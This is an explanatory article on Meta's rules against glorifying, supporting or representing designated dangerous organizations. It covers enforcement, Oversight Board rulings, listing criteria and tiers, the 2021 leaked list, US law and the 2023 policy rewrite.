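# Platform bans on praising, supporting or representing dangerous organizations

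## What these policies are and who enforces them

Large social media platforms keep lists of groups and people they regard as dangerous, such as terrorist organizations, hate groups and drug cartels. They ban the listed groups' own accounts and remove posts in which other users glorify a listed group, help it or speak on its behalf. The best documented of these rules is Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, which applies on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A group, person, event or ideology on Meta's list is called a designated entity. Meta sorts these entities into two tiers and puts wider limits on what users may say about those in Tier 1, which includes the terrorist, hate and criminal organizations.

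In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women. The Taliban is a Tier 1 entity. That same day, an Urdu-speaking reviewer removed the post as praise of a terrorist organization, and a second reviewer agreed on appeal. Five weeks later, Meta admitted the mistake and restored the post, since its rules had always allowed news reporting on listed groups. *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, found it understandable that both reviewers read the post as praise, given their instructions.

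### From upload to appeal

Software checks a post when the user uploads it. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a trained model, or classifier, predicts whether the post breaks a given rule. Separate enforcement software then uses the prediction to decide whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. If a post matches, or nearly matches, content Meta has already judged to break its rules, the software can act without a new assessment.

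Human reviewers handle the posts that software cannot settle. Meta ranks these posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. User reports go into the same system, and software may close a report without human review. In the newspaper's case, somebody clicked the report button but never finished the form. The click alone triggered a classifier, which sent the post to a reviewer.

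A reviewer who finds a violation selects the rule the post broke but doesn't have to record why, which is why Meta could not explain to the Oversight Board how two reviewers had made the same error. Meta removes the post and may add a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards restricting or disabling the account. The user can appeal for another review and, if Meta upholds the removal, ask the Board to take the case.

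Meta says in *How technology detects violations* that, for most violation categories, its technology finds over 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. Because that percentage covers only content Meta acted on, it doesn't show how many removals were right or how many violating posts nobody found. In the newspaper's case, the Board asked how removals under the dangerous organizations policy were split between machines and humans, but Meta did not answer because it could not verify the data in time. Meta gave only partial answers when the Board asked how accurately reviewers enforced the bans on praise and support, and what share of removals Meta later reversed.

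### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a removal that the rules did not call for, like that of the newspaper's post. A false negative is a post that breaks the rules but stays up, such as a recruiting notice for Islamic State that neither software nor users caught. People who study moderation call these errors over-enforcement and under-enforcement when they occur in large numbers.

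Catching more banned posts tends to mean removing more permitted ones. A classifier gives each post a score, and Meta has to choose the score at which the software acts. A lower threshold removes more recruiting notices but also more newspaper reports. In Meta's own example, a misleading image reappears both as a plain screenshot and with two small wording changes that make its headline accurate. The software will miss the screenshot if it acts too cautiously and remove millions of harmless posts if it acts too readily.

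Real violations are rare, which makes it hard to remove them without also removing many permitted posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users write 100,000 posts naming a listed group and that 2,000 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would remove 1,800 posts correctly and 4,900 by mistake. Nearly three in four removals would be wrong, even though the classifier sorted about 95% of all the posts correctly.

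The author of a wrongly removed post has a reason to complain and can appeal through the platform. A recruiting notice that the platform misses comes to light only if another user reports it or a researcher goes looking for it.

### Who a post names and what it does

Consider two posts:

- "The Taliban have done a good job of repairing the roads in our district."
- "Somebody should set fire to the town hall tonight."

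The arson post breaks a conduct-based rule, which depends on what the post does. It calls for violence, and would do so even if the target were a bank. No platform would object to the road post if it said "the district council" instead of "the Taliban", so any rule that catches it is identity-based, meaning that it depends on who the post mentions or, in other cases, who is speaking.

Meta's policy mixes these principles. Meta lists organizations and people for their behaviour online and offline, and above all for their ties to violence. Other people's posts then come under the policy if they refer to a listed group, though Meta allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Since a rewrite in 2023, the main prohibition has been on glorification, which includes justifying or celebrating the group's violence or hate, so it depends partly on the group's conduct. But Meta also reserves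 the right to remove positive references to a Tier 1 entity that glorify no violence if the user has not made the intent clear, and it could remove the road post on that ground.

Enforcing these policies by name is defensible, because software and reviewers with long queues can find a name far more easily than an attitude. Meta told the Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because doing so introduces subjectivity and bias and does not scale. Listed groups also publish propaganda that contains no violence, sometimes through outlets that pose as independent media, and the Board accepted that limiting the harm from it is a legitimate aim.

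People have innocent reasons to name a listed group, and more of them when the group runs the country. An Afghan can hardly discuss schools or traffic without mentioning the Taliban. In September 2021, according to internal documents that journalists obtained and the Board cited, Meta made an exception so that users could share the Afghan interior ministry's posts on subjects such as new traffic regulations. The exception suggests that the rule covered posts that Meta did not want to restrict.

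Identity matters on the speaker's side too. In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organization of the early twentieth century that Meta lists as a hate organization. The account had posted nothing else. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta would have removed the same photograph as a content violation had it appeared in an ordinary post. As a profile picture, Meta took it for a declaration of what the account was for. (The account's name also contained a racial slur, which broke a separate rule.)

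### The Oversight Board

Meta pays for the Board through a trust. It announced $130 million in 2019 and, according to the Oversight Board, later promised another $150 million. In 2026 Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, announced that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028 (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Quartz (2026) reported that the parties had not disclosed the sum, but *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, in MediaPost, cited Reuters for a figure of $13 million. Meta cannot punish a ruling by taking back money already committed to the trust, but it can decline to pay more when the trust runs down.

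Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals has 15 days to apply to the Board. The applicant may be the person who posted the content or a person who reported it, so the Board can hear complaints that Meta wrongly left content up as well as complaints that it wrongly removed it. The applicant must have an active Facebook or Instagram account, which appears to exclude someone whose only account Meta has disabled. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. The Board chooses which cases to take, and a panel of five members normally hears each one, with at least one member from the region the content mainly affects.

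The Board's ruling on the post binds Meta. The company has seven days to restore or remove the content, unless doing so could violate the law. It must also check whether identical posts in a parallel context remain on the platform and act on them where it has the capacity. The legal exception matters more here than in most areas of moderation because some countries make praising terrorism a crime. The Board cannot take a case if the content is criminally unlawful in a country connected with it and a decision to allow it could expose Meta, its staff or the Board to criminal liability.

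Meta must respond publicly within 60 days to the Oversight Board's recommendations about its rules, but it does not have to follow them. In the newspaper's case, Meta had restored the post more than six months before the ruling, so the binding part of the decision changed nothing on the platform. Only the seven recommendations could help other newspapers in the future. They covered matters such as the definition of praise and the number of people checking for wrongful removals. Reports of how often Meta follows the Board's recommendations differ. MediaPost reported over 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, with about 75% implemented, while the Board reported on its website in 2026 that it had made over 250, with 60% implemented or in progress.

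Two other kinds of Board document often come up in disputes over this policy. A summary decision is a short ruling on a case in which Meta has already admitted its error and reversed its decision. Only the panel votes on it, not the full Board. A policy advisory opinion is the Board's advice on a general rule rather than a particular post. Meta has to request one, the Board may refuse, and the advice, like the Board's other recommendations, is not binding.

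For most of its existence, the Oversight Board could review decisions about posts but not decisions to disable whole accounts. That changed in 2026 with a case that Meta referred. The Board presented it as a chance to widen its remit in *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts*. Meta also referred the Iron Guard account case later that year.

### How the rules developed

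Platforms began removing terrorist material on a large scale in the mid-2010s, when Islamic State was using social media to recruit and circulate its videos. In 2017 Facebook, YouTube, Microsoft and Twitter founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The forum now coordinates the industry's response to attacks, according to Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*.

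By 2022 Facebook had expanded its rule beyond terrorism to hate groups and criminal organizations, in three tiers, and defined praise to include merely speaking positively about a listed entity. In the American English version, Meta had originally stated that it might remove content whose intent was unclear. In December 2021 it changed this to removing such content by default, but five months later it still had not updated the Urdu version. In 2023 Meta replaced praise with the narrower category of glorification but kept the default of removing unclear content.

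In January 2025 Meta promised to allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes. It would rely more on users' reports for less severe violations, but its automated systems would keep searching for illegal and high-severity material, including terrorism. A few months later, Meta claimed in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta measured this itself and only for one country, so the figure offers little reassurance to publishers elsewhere, such as an Urdu newspaper in Hyderabad. Because the automated searches for terrorism continued, the ban on praising, supporting or representing dangerous organizations probably benefited less from the change than most of Meta's policies did.

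*Detecting violations* puts the number of Meta's reviewers at more than 15,000 worldwide, and Meta has paid contractors such as Accenture for some of the work. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would cut back on these vendors and rely more on systems built on large language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta promises to hand a task to a new model only after it has consistently outperformed the existing system in tests, and to leave the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people. It also expects the new systems to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. That could matter a good deal for this rule, since its documented errors are concentrated in languages other than English. But the early results Meta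 published cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and don't measure how well the new systems distinguish a news report about the Taliban from praise of it.

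## How a group or person is listed

Meta must list an organization as dangerous before a reviewer can remove a post for glorifying it. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, a Facebook witness said in general terms that specialists on the public policy team study the group or person closely and consult experts around the world. The witness gave one example, a woman whom Facebook had listed and removed after she said the "14 words", a white supremacist slogan. Facebook had considered the slogan "along with other signals", which the witness did not name.

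Meta gives the most weight to ties to violence in these judgements, and says it uses the same definitions for every region and ideology. For armed groups, it also considers how far they distinguish combatants from civilians, according to Meta's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), a reply to the Oversight Board. Meta does not say who makes the final decision or describe any step at which a group can answer the evidence before Meta lists it.

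### Six definitions in two tiers

Meta publishes its definitions of the organizations it lists. The first three categories below belong to Tier 1 and the other three to Tier 2.

| Category | Who qualifies | Non-state actors only? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist organization | An actor that carries out, advocates or substantially supports planned violence in pursuit of a political, religious or ideological aim. The violence must cause or attempt death or serious harm to civilians or others outside the fighting, or do major property damage linked to such harm. The actor must intend to coerce, intimidate or influence a population, a government or an international organization. | Yes |
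| Hate entity | An organization or individual that spreads and encourages hate against people for protected characteristics, such as race or religion. Meta looks for at least some of four behaviours: violence, threats or dangerous harassment; repeated hate speech; representing hate ideologies or listed hate entities; glorifying or supporting them. | No |
| Criminal organization | Three or more people who share a name, colours, a hand gesture or other recognized signs, and who commit or threaten crimes such as homicide, drug trafficking or kidnapping. | No |
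| Violent non-state actor | An actor that does at least one of the following: repeatedly attacks government, military or other armed groups in an armed conflict without intentionally and explicitly targeting civilians; deprives communities of critical infrastructure or natural resources; repeatedly attacks infrastructure without causing death or serious harm to civilians. | Yes |
| Violence inducing entity | An actor that aims to police, fight or control immigration by violence without the state's authority, or to disrupt by violence a government body that does so. It must also have taken a substantial step towards that aim on Meta's platforms and have threatened or incited severe violence more than once. | Yes |
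| Hate banned entity | An actor that repeatedly engages in hateful conduct or rhetoric but falls short of Tier 1, because it has not practised or explicitly advocated violence or has too few links to entities already listed. | Yes |

Individuals can enter Tier 1 without belonging to any group. Meta lists the perpetrators of attacks that kill or seriously injure three or more people, and it counts anyone who has committed two or more murders on separate occasions as a serial murderer. It also lists four ideologies: Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism and white separatism.

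A rebel army's tier depends mostly on its victims. A group that attacks only soldiers belongs in Tier 2, where users have more freedom to discuss it. If it also bombs markets to frighten the population into submission, it counts as a terrorist organization and moves to Tier 1. A national army that bombs the same markets falls into neither category, because both cover only non-state actors. This put Syria's rebels at a disadvantage under Bashar al-Assad, because his government could post freely while Meta removed their speeches.

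### Names taken from US government lists

As written, Meta's policy also places everyone on three US government lists in Tier 1, even if Meta disagrees with a listing. The State Department keeps a list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations, and knowingly giving one of them material support is a crime. The Treasury keeps a sanctions list of Specially Designated Global Terrorists, which George W. Bush created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The third list names foreign drug traffickers, whom the government calls Specially Designated Narcotics Trafficking Kingpins.

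The United States' 2025 designation of drug cartels as terrorist organizations probably had little effect on Meta's list, because Meta already treated cartels as criminal organizations in Tier 1. Its current policy gives an appeal to send care packages to the Sinaloa Cartel as an example of banned material aid. For a cartel already in Tier 1, the US designation added a second ground for the listing but did not change the limits on users' speech. According to ThreatCluster's *Meta Disrupts Mexican Cartel Operations on Social Media* (2026), an automated news summary, Meta suspended thousands of accounts linked to Latin American cartels. Those accounts recruited young people, advertised drugs and organized violence, all of which Meta could have punished without the US designation.

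Antifascist groups are harder to classify under Meta's policy. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order designating antifa a domestic terrorist organization, but antifa is a leaderless movement, and the three lists in the policy do not include domestic designations. Later that year the US government put several antifascist groups abroad on its terrorism lists. That should have brought them into Tier 1, but outsiders can't confirm it because Meta keeps its own list secret. The same applies to the A/I Collective in Italy. The State Department listed it in August 2026 for allegedly aiding antifa and Hamas, Charles (2026) reported in *State Dept. Takes Massive Action Against Group Aiding Antifa, Hamas* for the conservative site Townhall.

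Meta did not need to list antifa to restrict posts about it in 2026. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) describes a new rule in Meta's policy on violence and incitement. A post containing the word "antifa" may break the rule if it also contains what Meta calls a threat signal. These signals include an announcement that you will bring a weapon to an event, but also a picture of a weapon, a reference to vandalism or a mention of a historic battle. Read literally, the rule could apply to a post comparing today's antifascists with the soldiers of the Second World War.

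### How an entity leaves the list

In January 2024 Meta announced a new rule for removing names from every category of the list. According to Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update*, an entity must meet three conditions:

- It is not on any of the three US lists.
- It no longer takes part in violence or hate.
- It is not a symbol of violence or hate, and nobody uses it to incite violence or spread hateful propaganda.

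Meta therefore keeps a group on its list as long as the US lists it, and a US delisting alone does not remove it. Names could also linger on the list before the rule changed. Just Security's 2021 analysis *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* found several Houthi groups on Facebook's list months after the Biden administration had revoked the Yemeni movement's status as a Foreign Terrorist Organization. The Colombian guerrilla movement FARC signed a peace accord in 2016, but both Washington and Facebook still listed it five years later.

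Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew Assad in December 2024, tested the new rule. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's interim president while both he and HTS were in Tier 1. In July 2025 the Trump administration revoked the group's status as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, as Reuters reported in *US revokes foreign terrorist designation for Syria’s HTS* (2025). Three months later, Meta was still considering whether to delist the group, according to the Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025).

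Britain delisted HTS in October 2025 and Canada in December, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights' *Delisting Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and al-Nusra from UN Sanctions* (2026). A Security Council committee did the same in February 2026, according to Daraj's *From the Terrorist Lists to Fighting Terrorism*. Meta's rule did not yet allow it to follow, because HTS was still a Specially Designated Global Terrorist in the United States and so failed Meta's first condition. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported the end of that listing on August 24, 2026, more than twenty months after HTS took Damascus. Washington also lifted its designation of the Syrian state that day, according to AFP's *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list* (2026). Meta could now delist HTS if it was satisfied on the other two conditions, but there is no public list where a Syrian user could check whether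 it has.

While the listing stood, Meta made exceptions for al-Sharaa. From February 2025 it told reviewers to leave up official statements he made as president, and from May it told them to allow positive references to him. It had no such guidance for any other member of his government, and it did not tell users about the change before the Board disclosed it. The Board objected to the secrecy because Syrians who did not know about the exceptions could not use them.

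### The list leaked in 2021

On October 12, 2021, The Intercept published a snapshot of Facebook's list, with minor redactions. The list was based on a 2012 rule that banned organizations with a record of terrorist or violent criminal activity. By the time of the leak, it had grown to more than 4,000 people and groups, according to The Intercept's *Revealed*. Facebook sorted them into five categories: hate, crime, terrorism, militarized social movements and violent non-state actors. At the time, it also had three tiers, and users could freely discuss the groups in Tier 3.

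Terrorism accounted for 70% of Tier 1, and the names in that category were overwhelmingly from the Middle East and South Asia. Of more than a thousand listed terrorist groups, only a few dozen were based in North America or Western Europe. The criminal category was almost entirely American street gangs and Latin American cartels, whose members are mostly Black or Latino. Tier 1 also included close to 500 hate groups, more than half of them white supremacist. Facebook had placed about 900 militia groups, mostly right-wing, American and white, in Tier 3, where the rules were lighter.

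Nearly 1,000 entries in the terrorism category gave the Treasury's sanctions list as their source. Many included passport and telephone numbers that also appear on that list, which suggests that Facebook copied them. Other entries cited private companies that track extremists.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, who reviewed the documents, concluded that Facebook had built two systems and applied the heavier penalties to Muslim regions and communities. Ángel Díaz, a law lecturer at UCLA, suspected that Facebook had created a milder category for militias because they had political support on the American right. Facebook denied favouring them and said it sorted groups by behaviour. It pointed out that it listed over 250 white supremacist groups, while the United Nations, the European Union and five national governments had designated only thirteen between them.

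The regional totals alone can't settle this argument, because they may reflect where armed groups operate as well as whom Washington sanctions, and they don't show how many posts Facebook removed. Individual entries are better evidence that the list was too broad. Facebook listed the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company and a British-based Palestinian aid fund under terrorism, alongside the Somali militants of al-Shabab. The full list also contained a medical university that was working on a Covid vaccine, more than 200 musical acts and a Kashmiri child soldier who had died at 14. A government may have reasons to cut off a tractor maker's money, but those reasons hardly justify a rule that could stop an Iranian farmer from recommending its tractors on Facebook.

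The complaint about militias is somewhat weaker now that Meta has abolished Tier 3. Groups that fit the definition of a violence inducing entity are now in Tier 2, where users may not glorify them. Meta still draws directly on the US lists for Tier 1.

### The dispute over publishing the list

According to the legal database CYRILLA, the Oversight Board has asked Meta several times to publish the list or at least some examples. The Board believes people can't follow the rule if they don't know which groups it covers. Meta partly borrowed its system from governments, which generally publish their terrorist designations, but it keeps its own list secret.

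A Meta representative told Canada's parliament that listed groups try to get around its rules and that the company has to protect its staff, according to openparliament.ca. When the list leaked, Facebook also cited legal risks, but it gave The Intercept no information about any specific threat to employees. As of October 2026, Meta still cites security, legal risk and circumvention as its reasons for not publishing the list.

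These reasons for withholding names are weak for those Meta takes from US government lists, which are already public. They are more persuasive for groups that Meta has identified through its own research. A network that learns of its listing before Meta has found all its accounts can rename them, and a group that objects to the word "terrorist" may sue. Meta could publish only the names from the US lists. In 2024 it agreed to a smaller step, linking its policy to the public US lists, but it had not done so by October 2025.

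Meta has also resisted releasing totals. According to the digital rights group SMEX, Meta argued that figures about the list could be misinterpreted unless it also published the names, which it refuses to do. That argument would justify withholding any information about the list for as long as Meta kept the list secret.

Oromo users in Ethiopia learned from the leak that Facebook had listed the Oromo Liberation Army as a violent non-state actor. According to Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021), many said Facebook was silencing activists who did not belong to the group, and some said they could not even mention its name. But the rules for that category allowed users to praise a group's non-violent acts. If the complaints were accurate, Facebook was removing posts that its own rules permitted, and users who didn't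 know the group's category could not argue this on appeal.

### Whether US law requires it

Facebook has to follow US law on designated terrorists and other sanctioned parties, as Brian Fishman, its policy director for dangerous organizations, said when the list leaked. But that law requires much less than Facebook's policy did. Just Security counted hundreds of names on the list that the US government had never designated and that US law did not require Facebook to ban.

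18 U.S.C. § 2339B prohibits knowingly providing material support, including "any service", to a group that the U.S. government has designated a Foreign Terrorist Organization. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the ban even for help with a group's peaceful activities, reasoning that such help frees resources for violence. But it held that the statute covers only support given in coordination with the group or at its direction. Someone who praises Hamas on his own initiative is therefore not providing material support, and it is hard to see how Facebook would be providing it by leaving his post up.

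Private lawsuits have also had little success. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their services and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that the companies had treated Islamic State much like any other user, and that failing to remove it did not amount to knowingly taking part in the attack. The ruling concerned civil liability and did not decide whether a platform would be liable for deliberately helping a terrorist group. The Court did not rely on Section 230, which shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, though lower courts had used it to dismiss similar claims.

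A company runs the greatest legal risk when it knowingly provides an account to a designated group, because an account is more plausibly a service to that group than a stranger's post is. Just Security considered even this risk small in 2021. Twitter had hosted Taliban officials and had allowed Hamas and Hezbollah accounts for years without the government charging it with a crime. Meta may reasonably be more cautious than Twitter was, but US law still gives it a reason to close a listed group's accounts and very little reason to remove a bystander's praise.

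### Arguments for and against listing by name

If US law doesn't require the speech bans, Meta needs another reason for them. One is consistency, since a list lets specialists decide once for all reviewers which groups are terrorist organizations. Without a list, thousands of reviewers would each have to decide whether a rebel movement in a country they may never have visited was one. Some would get it wrong, and others would follow their own politics.

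A list also lets a platform act quickly against a whole organization. When Meta lists a group, it can remove the group's known accounts together instead of waiting for each to post something violent. Meta's own researchers found this tactic effective against hate groups. A rule based only on conduct would leave up the page of a recruiter who posted only charity appeals and football results, and he could use it to gather an audience and then approach its members in private. The reasoning in *Holder* applies here too, because an organization that can do its peaceful business on Facebook has more time and money for violence.

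Critics reply that errors in the list affect every user. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) argues that policies from the War on Terror shaped Meta's rules and led the company to confuse political discussion with support for terrorism. Government lists also have well-known faults. A Tech Against Terrorism report on designation (2023) discusses unclear definitions of terrorism, pre-emptive punishment and lack of transparency among the problems for people's rights. A platform that copies a government list also copies its faults and applies them to people far from the country that drew it up.

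The damage is worst where a listed group governs, as the Taliban does. EFF, a digital rights organization, raised this problem after the leak. Some listed groups also run in elections. Since 2023 Meta has let users discuss them as candidates, but the groups still can't have accounts. Mona Shtaya of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy told The Intercept that this could keep voters from engaging equally with the different campaigns. She and others contrasted Meta's treatment of Palestinians, who can hardly avoid mentioning Hamas, with its treatment of Ukraine, where it quickly changed its rules to let users praise the Azov Battalion despite the unit's neo-Nazi sympathies.

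Names can also mislead the people enforcing the list. In May 2021 Facebook deleted posts by Palestinians documenting Israeli violence at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Judging from an internal memo, its staff had confused the mosque with a listed organization that had "Al-Aqsa" in its name.

Much of the case for a list concerns the organizations' own accounts, money and recruits, while most objections concern what other people may say. Meta could use the list only against the organizations themselves and judge other people's posts by their content alone. But a banned group can ask its supporters to post its statements for it. Meta gave the Board this reason for also banning users from passing on a listed group's official messages, unless users make clear that they are reporting, discussing or condemning the messages.

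## Glorification, support and representation

Meta bans users from glorifying, supporting or representing a listed group, its activities or its members. The bans do not cover peaceful advocacy for a political outcome, so a user may call for an independent Kashmir even though armed groups on the list want the same thing.

### Glorification

Meta defines glorification in three ways, and a post has to match only one of them:

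- Justifying the group's violent or hateful acts, by claiming that a moral, political, logical or other reason makes them acceptable. Meta's example is "Hitler did nothing wrong."
- Celebrating the group's violence or hate, or describing it as an achievement. Meta's example, about a Kashmiri militant group, is "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir."
- Wishing to belong to the group, or to be the perpetrator of an attack on Meta's list, as in "I wish I can join ISIS and be part of the Khilafah."

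The first two forms of glorification must concern a group's violence or hate, so a user who says that a listed group runs good schools has not glorified it. The third form has no such requirement, so a user who says they want to join Islamic State to drive an ambulance has still glorified it, at least as Meta words the rule.

Meta's Kashmir example is hard to generalize from. A defence analyst could write that a rebel army is winning a war without welcoming it. Presumably the phrase "free and independent" makes the sentence a celebration because it adopts the group's own account of its aims. But users are allowed to advocate Kashmiri independence and to make factual statements about listed groups. The example seems to break the rule by combining two claims that a user could make separately.

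In its internal guidance from 2023, which The Intercept obtained, Meta classes as glorification a post arguing that the September 11 attacks would not have happened without American aggression abroad. It allows a post that responds to Taliban advances by suggesting that Washington reassess its strategy in Afghanistan. The September 11 post explains an attack without necessarily excusing it, and historians often offer such explanations. Under the public definition, it should be allowed unless the author adds that the attackers were right.

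The internal definition is wider, covering posts that amplify or justify a group's violent or hateful beliefs and posts that describe its violence as effective. That would explain the Kashmir example, but the Taliban post should then break the rule too, since it implies that the Taliban's campaign was working. David Greene of EFF told The Intercept that he struggled to find general principles behind the examples.

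### Support

Meta divides support into material support and other support. Material support means improving a group's finances, giving it material aid or recruiting for it. One of Meta's examples is "Donate to the KKK!", so asking others for money is enough. Meta also counts moving money away from a group if this improves its finances, which presumably covers hiding its funds.

Other support means issuing a call to action for the group, or passing on information or resources on its behalf, including its official statements. Meta's example of a call to action is "Contact the Atomwaffen Division" followed by a telephone number. The Atomwaffen Division is a neo-Nazi group.

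Users can easily break the rule on official statements by accident. Meta's example of a statement made "on behalf of" a group is a direct quotation without a caption that condemns it, discusses it neutrally or reports it as news, although the phrase suggests somebody who works for the group or at least wants to help it. Under this rule, a student who copies a Hamas communiqué onto her page without comment has supported Hamas, whatever she thinks of it. Under *Holder*, US law would not treat her post as material support.

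### Representation

A user represents a listed organization by claiming to be the organization or one of its members, as in Meta's example "I am a grand dragon of the KKK." A user also represents it by creating a page, profile, group or event that the organization owns or that someone runs on its behalf, as in Meta's example of a page named "American Nazi Party".

A page counts as representing a dangerous organization if it is presented as the organization's own, so Meta does not have to prove a real connection. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, but it also covers a fake cartel page that a teenager sets up to impress his friends. Someone who says they left a group ten years ago does not represent it, because the rule covers only people who say they are current members.

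### What Meta removes in each tier

| Kind of post | Does Meta remove it for Tier 1? | Does Meta remove it for Tier 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification | Yes | Yes |
| Material support: money, aid, recruitment | Yes | Yes |
| Other support: official statements, calls to action | Yes | No |
| Representation | Yes | Yes |
| Unclear references, including favourable remarks about non-violent acts | It may | No |

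Users therefore have much more freedom to post about a Tier 2 rebel army. They can share its official statements without comment and praise its hospitals, but they can't celebrate its victories over government soldiers.

For attacks on its list, Meta also bans material that the perpetrator made, such as a manifesto, and other people's footage of the moment of the attack if victims are visible. Neither ban refers to the poster's attitude, unlike the ban on glorifying the attack.

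### The older ban on praise

Facebook's earlier rules banned content that praised a listed group or anything the group had done, but did not define praise. They also banned "coordination of support". In a decision recorded by CYRILLA about a Nazi quotation, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish examples of praise, support and representation. In 2021 Facebook published definitions and examples of all three. It described the revision as a formatting change and a record of adjustments it had already announced.

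The new definition of praise had four forms. Meta's log of changes to the policy shows what happened to each of them in the later rewrite:

| Form of praise | Meta's example | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking positively about a listed entity | "The fighters for the Islamic State are really brave!" | Nothing in the definition of glorification |
| Giving it a sense of achievement | "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr." | Celebrating or describing its violence or hate as an achievement |
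| Claiming that its hateful, violent or criminal conduct is justified | "Hitler did nothing wrong." | The same idea, but only for violent or hateful acts |
| Aligning oneself with it ideologically | "I stand with Brenton Tarrant." | Wishing to join it or to be the perpetrator |

(McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and Tarrant murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019.)

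The first form of praise, speaking positively about a designated entity, covered nearly any compliment, so the other forms were almost unnecessary. Meta banned it in full for Tier 1. For the rebel armies in Tier 2, Meta removed only praise of violence, so users could already praise the hospitals those armies ran. Meta did not ban praise of Tier 3, which contained militias and conspiracy networks.

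"Substantive support" covered the same five acts that Meta now divides between material and other support, and Meta banned all five for Tier 1 and Tier 2 entities. The definition of representation has not changed.

### The rewrite of 2023

On August 30, 2023, The Intercept reported that Meta had sent staff a new version of the policy. In the memo announcing it, Meta described the ban on praise as a "catch-all" that had helped it remove any praise of listed entities, but admitted that this approach "also removes social and political discourse" and caused enforcement problems. Better reviewers could not have prevented this over-removal, because the rule's definition of praise covered even a compliment about a Taliban road.

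Meta split praise into glorification, which remained forbidden, and "references". Users could make references if their posts explicitly mentioned one of eleven permitted contexts, such as elections or satire. "The onus is on the user to prove" that a post qualifies, according to the memo.

The public learned of the change in stages. Meta first added definitions of news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to the policy page and called this the first phase of a "praise policy revamp". According to the Oversight Board, the word "praise" was not removed from the page until December 2023. So for at least three months, staff had a definition of glorification that users could not read. The purpose listed in the log for the December revision is to streamline the tiers and their enforcement, with no reference to wrongful removals. In a notice updated on January 23, 2024, Meta acknowledged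 feedback that its definition of praise had been too broad.

The December revision allowed users to pass on statements and calls to action from Tier 2 rebel armies, but it tightened the rules for militias that moved from the old Tier 3 into Tier 2. Ángel Díaz had complained to The Intercept in August that the ban on glorification did not apply to right-wing militias, and the revision partly addressed his complaint.

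Díaz also argued that "glorification" was as vague as "praise", and The Intercept found the two definitions almost identical. Their clauses on justifying violence are nearly the same, but Meta dropped the word "criminal" and the clause on speaking positively, which had covered far more ordinary speech. A user who defends poor farmers for growing a cartel's coca is no longer glorifying the cartel unless he also defends its killings.

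Meta did not make the same change to its advertising rules. As of July 2026, its advertising standard still banned "praise, support or representation" of any listed entity in any tier. The community standard no longer defines praise, so advertisers cannot look up what the word means. A charity is allowed to post its thanks to a Tier 2 militia for letting an aid convoy through, but paying to promote that post could break the advertising standard. Meta has good reason to be stricter about messages it is paid to distribute, but that does not justify leaving "praise" undefined.

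### Unclear references

The narrower definition of glorification protects less speech about Tier 1 groups than it appears to. Meta may remove "unclear or contextless references" to these groups if the user has not clearly indicated their intent. Such references include unclear humour, references without a caption, and positive references that do not glorify violence or hate. Because of this last category, Meta can still remove much of the speech that it dropped from its definition of praise.

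A portrait of Osama bin Laden with no caption can fairly be called "unclear", because the user may be mourning him, mocking him or preparing a history lesson. The word describes a favourable remark poorly, because a user who writes that a group runs good clinics has made their opinion of the clinics clear. The reviewer doesn't know whether the user also approves of the group's bombings, and Meta lets the reviewer resolve that doubt against the user.

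Meta's policy is also inconsistent about how often it removes such posts. In one passage Meta "may" remove unclear references, in another it removes them, and in a third it removes content by default whenever the intention is ambiguous. Meta introduced the default after the Board's decision on a shared Al Jazeera post, according to CYRILLA. In the same revision, Meta told users that they could advocate for the human rights of listed people. The Board later criticized the default in the Urdu newspaper case because it allowed Meta to remove a news report if the publisher had not made clear that it was reporting (decision on CYRILLA).

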